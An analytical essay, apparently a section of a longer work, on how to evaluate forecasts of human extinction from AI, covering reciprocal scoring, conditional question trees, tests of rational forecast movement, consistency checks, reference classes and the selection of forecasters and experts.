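Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 in time to use the result, so researchers have looked for other ways to judge such forecasts. They can pay forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, ask which near-term events would change their minds, examine how their forecasts change over time, or check whether the forecasts contradict each other. Failing one of these tests is usually a good reason to distrust a forecast, but passing may show only that the forecaster is consistent.

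### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organizers split forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate. They pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the idea is that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

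Reciprocal scoring can reward a careless answer as much as a careful one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is stable once all three give it, because anyone who switched to a different number would lose the prize. Only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modeling, and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same number.

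In June 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to predict ten outcomes on 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third group was not scored, and its prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, where lower is better.

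| Group | People | Error of middle estimates | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the middle estimates and slightly worse on the whole range. This is good evidence that it can make people try to be accurate. But the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and the panel was apparently the 17 superforecasters in the last row, who were trying to predict real events. On the XPT's questions about years after 2030, participants were predicting each other's forecasts, and no outcome could correct them.

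The same paper reports a tournament on Covid-19 policies. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American lives 13 policies or combinations of policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of those estimates, because we can't observe what would have happened under different policies, although people sometimes take this tournament to be the test of accuracy. Later research supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy.

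The forecasters agreed closely about policies, but their combined estimates of total deaths, which can be checked, were far too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September.

### Shared errors and published numbers

Reciprocal scoring can reward a shared error even when everyone behaves sensibly. In the researchers' model, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. If α is the weight they put on the truth and π the weight they put on the prize, their best answer is

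forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is also the best guess about the others' average, so they do best by reporting it honestly. But suppose someone believes the risk is 1% and expects the others to say 5%. If they care three times as much about winning the prize as about reporting their true belief, their best answer is (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 4, or 4%. An unusually worried forecaster among skeptics would lower their answer for the same reason. After the Covid-19 tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference averaged only 15%.

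Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that forecasters needn't ignore facts they think others will miss. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts, but much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns arguments both sides have heard. A forecaster who thinks the other team is wrong to reject an argument still does best by predicting that the team will reject it.

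Forecasters can also easily match a published number. Anyone entering a new tournament on AI extinction can look up the XPT's medians of 0.38% and 3%, just as the three people in the pandemic example could look up 100 million. If the new forecasts are close to those medians, that may be because the participants had seen them.

### Why good predictors of others gave lower estimates

XPT participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every existential risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger and colleagues also report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. A skeptic could take this as a sign that the worried participants had poor judgment in general.

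It could also arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose the median forecast in a tournament is 1%. Hana believes the risk is 10% and guesses that the others will say 5%, while Ivan believes it is 0.5% and guesses 0.8%. Both assume that other people think somewhat as they do, and Ivan comes closer because most participants happen to share his view. If the median had been 10%, Hana would have come closer, and in neither case does the real risk affect the result.

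In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues called measures of this kind a "silver standard" and said that trust in them should rest on evidence such as success in predicting objective results. The XPT has so far provided little such evidence on AI risk, since accuracy on its resolved questions was practically unrelated to participants' long-range estimates. A good reciprocal score on a question about 2100 is therefore evidence that a forecaster understands other forecasters, and only indirect evidence of accuracy.

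### Near-term events that would change a forecast

Another approach is to ask forecasters what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that probability. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the researchers call the result a tree. They turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight skilled forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, judge how informative each question was.

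A question is informative if learning the answer would, on average, change the forecast a lot. A question about an alarming event scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen. On the researchers' scale, a question scoring 100% would be as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually by 2050, scored 6.3%. Another question scored 3.6%. It was about AI systems taking away people's rights or access to services by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

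The researchers also scored ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio means little, because it rests on quick judgments by only eight people. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone who relies on a platform's record, because accuracy on popular questions is accuracy about events that would hardly change these forecasters' estimates of extinction.

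In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the same approach with the 22 people mentioned earlier, 11 worried about AI and 11 skeptical. The participants debated online and in video calls over eight weeks in 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
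|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by five percentage points, mostly for reasons other than persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had reacted more strongly to the release of GPT-4 than they had expected. Only one gave a reason resembling an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

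Both sides could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they failed to persuade each other. Opponents in other debates also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

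The participants didn't expect events to settle their disagreement soon either. On average, the answer to even the best question about the years up to 2030 would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

Part of a conditional forecast can eventually be scored. If someone gives a 20% chance that an indicator will occur by 2030 and a 6% chance of extinction if it does, only the 20% can be checked against what happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Those who do will be consistent, but they could still be wrong about how much the indicator should change their estimate of extinction risk.

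### How a rational forecast moves

A rational forecast should equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later. Someone at 20% who expects to be at 30% next month should move to 30% now. So a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, since otherwise the average of their expected future forecasts would exceed 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one reason not to expect any near-term question to change the skeptics' forecasts much.

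The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test in 2021. They measured a forecast's movement by squaring each change in it and adding up the squares. They measured its uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If forecasts are rational, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

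Suppose a forecaster puts an event at 20%, and a report is due tomorrow. There is a 25% chance that it will raise the forecast to 50% and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 10%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%.

Expected movement: 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.20)² + 0.75 × (0.10 − 0.20)² = 0.03

Expected fall in uncertainty: 0.20 × 0.80 − (0.25 × 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.03

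A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again has moved by 0.27, while uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25. This could be bad luck on one question, but if it happens on many, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

Passing the test doesn't require much skill. Ben, who gave each of five events a 20% chance and saw one of them happen, passes perfectly. When the questions resolve, his movement is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64, or 0.80, and the fall in uncertainty is 5 × 0.16, also 0.80. Passing is even easier on a question that stays open until 2100, because a forecaster who never changes their forecast has no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The test therefore can't distinguish a constant forecast of 0.1% from one of 25%.

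An outside analyst applied the test to 199 AI questions on Metaculus in March 2023, using forecasts from the second half of the time each question had been open. The crowd's average movement was 0.022, and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.014. This excess movement suggests some overreaction but could be chance. Across all topics, questions with more excess movement tended to have worse Brier scores, possibly because surprising news causes both.

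For a long-range catastrophe forecast, repeated movement in one direction would be more revealing. The median on lbiii's extinction question doubled during 2025, from 1% to 2%. A rational forecaster at 1% should expect at most a 50% chance that their forecast will ever reach 2%, so one doubling isn't suspicious, especially since new forecasters had joined. Three doublings in a row should happen at most one time in eight.

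### Metaculus's date for weakly general AI

Forecast dates are harder to judge. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was April 2027. By July 2026, it was August 2028. The median had moved 16 months later in 11 months, which looks like the kind of drift that rational forecasters should avoid.

Much of this movement could be rational, because a forecast date should move later when the event doesn't happen. Suppose that in August 2025 the crowd had expected a constant monthly chance of arrival, with a median wait of 20 months. That implies about a 32% chance that such a system would arrive within 11 months. If it didn't arrive, the median wait would still be 20 months, and the date would move to March 2028. The passage of time alone would therefore explain 11 of the 16 months. The other five could reflect disappointing news or a change in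 who was forecasting.

Turning the dates into probabilities doesn't help much with only two observations. If we again assume a constant monthly chance, the probability of arrival by April 2027 fell from 50% to about 22%. Movement is (0.50 − 0.22)², or 0.078, and the fall in uncertainty is 0.25 − 0.22 × 0.78, also 0.078. The match is uninformative because a single revision that starts at 50% always passes. A useful test would need many dated forecasts of arrival by a fixed date. If the crowd failed that test, we would have a reason to distrust its dates, but no direct reason to distrust its estimates of catastrophe.

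### Contradictions between forecasts

Some contradictions are obvious as soon as people answer. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of 1,479 people for giving impossible answers to at least two questions, such as a 25th percentile that was higher than their 50th.

Related questions allow a stricter check. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the question of whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100 with each of four indicators. Users forecast the risk if the indicator occurs and the risk if it doesn't. The overall forecast should then be

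P(catastrophe) = P(indicator) × P(catastrophe, given the indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(catastrophe, given no indicator)

If the indicator has a 20% chance and the risk is 6% with it and 2% without it, the overall risk must be 2.8%. Someone who gives 2% as the overall risk has made a mistake, though the formula doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong. This check wasn't possible in the adversarial collaboration because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for the risk without the indicator. They calculated it from the other answers.

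They also give two hypothetical forecasters whose numbers satisfy the formula.

| | Chance of the indicator | Risk if it occurs | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Skeptical forecaster | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |

The worried forecaster has in mind an indicator that is good news, and the skeptic has in mind a different one that is bad news. Both forecasters are perfectly consistent, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the risk.

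A contradiction between crowd forecasts is hard to interpret. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% from any cause and 2% from AI. If the two questions had defined extinction in the same way, these forecasts would contradict each other, since one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. But each person could still have been consistent, because different people answered the two questions.

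Comparing a forecaster's estimates for different dates can also show what they must believe for those estimates to be consistent. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of AI disasters over a thousand years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% chance they gave to an existential catastrophe by then. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because the thousand-year question covers milder disasters and the skeptics expect the danger to come later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The skeptics also expected AI to outperform people at most work well before 2450, so their low estimate depends on people keeping control of such AI for a long time.

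## Arguments over whether skill carries over to an unprecedented event

The fourth premise of the transfer claim is that skill extends to a kind of event that has never happened. Consistency tests cannot establish this, since a forecaster can pass all of them without knowing anything about whether AI will kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Apart from their statistical argument about rare events, they hold that nothing in the past resembles AI extinction closely enough for anyone to estimate its probability, so a good record on other questions is no evidence about it.

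### From coin tosses to extinction

Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's crash risk from accidents among comparable drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor place such estimates on a spectrum, according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, using a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction much further along the spectrum than political events,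 with far less resemblance to any past case.

People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Scott Alexander, who puts the risk at 33%, agrees that base rates can't settle the question. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines someone pointing out that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity. An opponent could reply that about a dozen times, a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, which then wiped it out. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, gives

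P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of cases and s the number in which the event happened. For the inventions, it gives 1/102, or about 1%. For the successor species, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. Both counts are questionable. The first had to come out at zero, because nobody would be alive to count after a failure, and it is far from certain that each of those species wiped out its predecessor. But even with perfect counts, the formula can't show which list AI belongs on.

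*Not Even Wrong*, a more recent Cosmos Institute essay that sides with Narayanan and Kapoor, adds an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Some people defend their probability estimate as a personal degree of belief that needs no reference class. Hájek replies that anyone who forms a belief about a one-off event still has to decide what kind of event it is, and that each description suggests a different probability.

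A good theory can help people forecast events that nobody has observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to estimate the frequency of much larger impacts, and use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The method works because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, states that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe.

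### The election forecaster and the aliens

Without past cases or a theory to draw on, forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgment because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would take that prediction more seriously because of the person's election record.

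The comparison depends on the phrase "without any evidence." An alarm from a skilled forecaster is informative if the forecaster raises it more often when the event is really coming. A person who knows nothing about aliens would be equally likely to raise it either way, so the alarm is worthless however good their record. If the same person had spent months studying strange signals from a telescope, their record would be some reason to trust the alarm, because forecasting elections also tests how well a person weighs conflicting evidence. The comparison is therefore decisive only if nobody has useful evidence about AI extinction.

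Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has forecasting skill that carries over to an unprecedented event like AI catastrophe. They looked at the explanations that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave for their forecasts and found no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, an AI lowered global temperatures because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wiped out humanity. They saw nothing in the explanations that made the forecasters' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

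Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that skill carries over from some AI milestones to others. If a person has predicted benchmark results or economic effects well, they take that as evidence that the person will do so again. But they worry about what the milestone questions measure. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because Metaculus had defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results show even whether AI will replace workers. They would thus allow that a track record might help with the first of the two probabilities that Dina and Erik multiplied, the chance of very capable AI, if it is defined well enough, but they deny that it helps with the second, the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists.

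They don't apply this argument consistently. They write that if they had to rely on anyone's estimates, they would choose the forecasting experts' over the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. This preference for the lower estimate assumes that forecasting skill carries over to AI extinction. *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* also explicitly appeals to superforecasters' records to support their low estimates of extinction. If skill at forecasting geopolitics is no evidence about AI extinction, it can't be a reason to prefer the forecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%.

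### Two defenses of putting a number on it

Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman disclosed that she was a technical product manager at Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She wrote in her own name, but both organizations depend on people finding forecasts useful.

Hickman argues that people make forecasts about AI whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. She also thinks people can reason about events that lack a clear reference class. Her example is nuclear escalation, where the record consists of several close calls and one war in which a country used nuclear weapons. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting it to forecasting the 2024 American election using only the elections before 1804. He still recommends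 trying, because forecasting makes people ask how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a repeat of the XPT might produce different numbers. Hickman considers this an advantage, since forecasts should change with the news. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd put the probability at 34% within four days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera had published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The crowd's forecast was impressive and better than those of many commentators, but countries have invaded their neighbors many times and relevant news was arriving every week, so the question belongs with the Greek exit on Narayanan and Kapoor's spectrum.

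Another of Hickman's examples shows more clearly how numbers can expose inconsistent beliefs. One person puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The second person's numbers are consistent if they would drop to 9.2% without an attack. Hickman doesn't mention the first person's error, which nobody could have found if both people had described their views in words. Correcting it still leaves the two far apart, at one in 100,000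 and 10%.

Hickman comes closest to claiming that forecasting skill carries over when she suggests tracking who is repeatedly wrong about AI. She says people should be wary when someone who keeps being surprised by the pace of progress dismisses AI as hype, and that Metaculus's successes suggest its users understand what drives progress. The first point is reasonable. The second is harder to support, because the Metaculus median did about as well as a base rate on yes/no questions about AI. Neither point addresses whether people can control the AI they build.

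Karger makes a more modest case for these forecasts. In a 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Publishing a set of probabilities gives them a common starting point for disagreement. He compares it to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and economic growth since the 1960s. Inflation forecasts can eventually be checked against actual inflation, whereas a survey about extinction can only record how opinion changes.

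Karger recommends trying both XPT groups' numbers in any calculation that needs an estimate of the risk. If the conclusion is the same at 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't depend on which group one trusts. If it changes, whoever made the calculation should be less sure of it. This advice is sensible, and it doesn't assume that forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented events. But Karger doesn't claim that either group is right, and he says the true risk could lie outside their range, so a conclusion that holds at both 0.3% and 3% could still fail at 0.001% or 30%.

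### What good forecasters might bring to the question

Good forecasters look for base rates, update in small steps as evidence arrives and avoid extreme confidence. The best argument that their skill carries over to AI is that these habits don't depend on the subject, which would explain how people with no background in a region or an industry can forecast it well. A person who makes fewer mistakes about elections, epidemics and wars might therefore make fewer about AI. People also have to form some view of the danger, and they may as well rely on these forecasters, since no other source of estimates has a better record.

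Avoiding overconfidence is the habit most likely to help. According to Cosmos Institute, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 95% or more and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Forecasters who have learned how often near-certainties fail have good reason to distrust both figures. But they can't use that lesson to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Someone wary of extremes might raise 0.38% because it is close to zero, or leave it alone because most predictions of disaster have been wrong.

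The other two habits require information that may not exist. A forecaster who looks for a base rate has to choose between the hundred inventions and the dozen species. One who updates in small steps needs news that would justify raising or lowering the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that without such news, forecasters keep the views they had when they first took an interest in the subject.

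Cosmos Institute argues that superforecasters earned their calibration on short-range questions about events with a history of similar cases, where they could discover and correct their mistakes. No one has had that kind of practice with extinction. Their forecasting habits might still carry over to a new subject, but those habits help less when there is little evidence to guide a forecast.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further, suggesting that people should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old about an MRI scan but might give the two equal weight about a coming apocalypse. That seems too strong. Whether researchers can detect deception in an AI system is partly a technical question, and someone who understands the experiments is better placed to answer it than a child.

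Narayanan and Kapoor's later work also gives evidence a larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, they call AI escaping human control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further observation or research could help show whether the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. If research can make an AI catastrophe look more or less likely, some people will be better than others at judging that research, and the general habits of good forecasters become relevant. How relevant they are depends on how much the research can show and whether short-range scores identify the people who judge it best.

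*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the XPT, reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. They can't all have been specialists in every risk, so a general outlook probably carried over from one to another, perhaps a sense of how fragile the world is. That outlook may be sound or merely pessimistic. The XPT found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of AI risk, so short-range accuracy doesn't help to tell which.

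The newest rival source of forecasts is AI itself. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers: how likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%.

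Because AI programs now do about as well as good human forecasters on short-range questions, someone who accepts the transfer claim could argue for trusting this 10% too. But the programs in those tournaments were set up to forecast, whereas these models were answering a survey question. The models' agreement is also weak evidence, since they probably learned from much the same text, including people's published estimates. Longer reasoning hardly changed their answers but widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk.

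No rival has a better record than superforecasters on extinction, because nobody has a record on it. This may be a reason to prefer a superforecaster's estimate to a stranger's if one has to pick, but it isn't a reason to rely heavily on that estimate.

### Who becomes a forecaster or an expert

If forecasts of AI extinction depend mostly on the views people start with, it matters who makes them. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons to expect inflated estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they can reasonably worry that the change will be for the worse. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. No series of outcomes can expose this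 bias in the way that a few elections would expose a shared bias towards incumbents among election forecasters.

A selection effect may also skew the available arguments toward danger. Someone who finds an argument for danger convincing may spend years developing it and telling others, while someone who finds it unconvincing usually goes back to other work without writing a rebuttal. A newcomer who reads everything available would then find many more pages arguing for danger, even if the two sides had equally good arguments. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives this effect as one reason for his unease about estimates like an 80% chance of doom by 2070, though he still considers the risk important.

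Selection can also make a group of experts less worried. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risk to spend 50 hours on a forecasting project. Researchers who come to believe their work could kill everyone also have a reason to leave AI companies, which would make the remaining staff less worried on average. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study by Field found that experts disagree about the risk partly because some are more familiar than others with the main arguments of AI safety. That could mean that the unworried experts are uninformed, or that people who were already worried are more likely to read the arguments.

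Self-selection probably raised the superforecasters' estimates. Three of them told Karger they didn't want to take part in the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Adding three very low answers to the 88 superforecasters who forecast AI risk would hardly change the median, but others may have stayed away for the same reason without telling him.

A larger difference in who takes part can change a panel's median forecast a hundredfold, even if nobody changes their own estimate. Suppose 1,000 people could join a panel, of whom 200 put the risk at 10% and 800 put it at 0.1%. If half of the worried people and a tenth of the others join, the panel will have 100 worried members and 80 unworried ones, and its median will be 10%. If only a fifth of the worried people join, there will be 40 of them against the same 80, and the median will be 0.1%.

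Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them, and people tend to mention only the ones that support their own view. Selection also affects the number of worried experts more than the quality of their arguments. A seismologist who chose the profession out of fear of earthquakes may still be right about a fault line. If many experts are worried because worried people chose to enter the field, their number is poor evidence of danger, and judging whether they are right requires examining their reasons.

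### From "unreliable" to "low"

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts are little better than guesses, it does not follow that the danger is small or that people can ignore it. Alexander calls that inference the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead.

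Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No one would know what was going to happen, but few people would find that reassuring. Listing 99 other things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts, wouldn't show that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely and anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more.

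His own rule is that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This has the same weakness as the list, because dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" is as arbitrary as dividing it into a hundred scenarios. If total uncertainty justified 50% for extinction by AI, it would also justify 50% for extinction by a virus and 50% for extinction by an asteroid, although at most one of the three can happen. Total uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* concludes more carefully that the difficulty of prediction is an argument against extreme confidence in either direction.

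*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* uses Covid-19 to argue against the view that uncertainty rules out high estimates in particular. In February 2020, people who gave a 90% chance of disaster were right, even though the situation was new and they got many details wrong. The example shows that a confident forecast about a new situation can be justified, but people forecasting Covid-19 could compare it with earlier pandemics and had new case counts every day. Correct predictions of a disaster are also easy to find after it has happened.

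What a person should conclude from an unreliable forecast depends on what they would believe without it. Suppose they give the forecast a weight of w, their probability that it is worth trusting, and otherwise fall back on another estimate. Then

final estimate = w × forecast + (1 − w) × fallback

With a weight of 30% on the forecast and 70% on the fallback, the results for the two XPT medians are as follows.

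| | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' forecast of 3% | 0.97% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| Superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% | 0.18% | 0.81% | 7.1% |

The same distrust of the experts' 3% forecast can lower the final estimate to 0.97% or raise it to 7.9%, depending on the fallback estimate. With a fallback of 10%, the final estimate differs little whether the forecast came from AI experts or superforecasters. Giving the forecasts no weight would leave only the fallback, which needs its own justification. Someone who thinks of AI as one more invention will choose a lower fallback than someone who thinks of it as a successor species.

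*My P(doom) is 17.42%* shows how much a forecast can depend on how far the writer trusts their own analysis. The writer's analysis of the arguments gave a 42.22% chance of doom, which became 17.42% after an allowance for the analysis being wrong. This was higher than in an earlier version, mostly because the writer had decided to discount the analysis less. The old method had reduced the risk by more than a factor of ten. If the fallback estimate, used in case the analysis is wrong, is close to zero, 17.42% corresponds to a weight of about 41% on the analysis. A weight of 10% would have given about 4%. Since the choice of weight is debatable and can change the answer fourfold, the decimals in 17.42% are meaningless.

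Risk researchers recommend treating a probability as useful but incomplete. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that a subjective probability describes what an assessor believes given what they know, and that it should come with a statement of how strong that knowledge is. A 1% risk based on thousands of observed asteroids and a 1% risk based on a hunch may justify the same bet today. But the estimate based on a hunch is much more likely to change, so further research and easily reversed measures are more valuable in that case.

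### Who has to prove what

Nobody can prove a particular probability of AI catastrophe, so much of the policy dispute is about who has to justify theirs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It finds that the two sides use different standards of evidence and disagree about whether precaution is premature or overdue. Only two speakers argued that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, while five argued that other catastrophic threats matter more.

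Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Since advocates of restricting AI development rely on high estimates of the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor think these advocates must defend those estimates, including against the charge of upward bias. They therefore leave possible underestimates out of their discussion, though they say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

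This is a principle about when governments may use force. It can be right even if the risk is high, so it can't show that the risk is low. It also overlooks the people who bear the risk. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone to it without their consent, and they could reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader added that if forecasts are so unreliable, they can't be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman also asks how much restrictions would increase it. These objections are fair, because a claim about how restrictions would affect the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented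 event.

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in *AI as Normal Technology*, such as early warning systems, research funding and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. But they also favor promoting competition and the open release of models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to do this cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is good only if such an AI is unlikely or would give plenty of warning, so it depends on an unproven estimate, just as the case for restrictions does.

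People who worry more about delay start from the same uncertainty. *Radical Optionality* warns that not knowing how AI will develop makes it tempting to wait, and that waiting has its own risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. This is a strong argument for hiring experts and setting up institutions, which cost little if the danger turns out to be small, but a much weaker argument for halting AI development.

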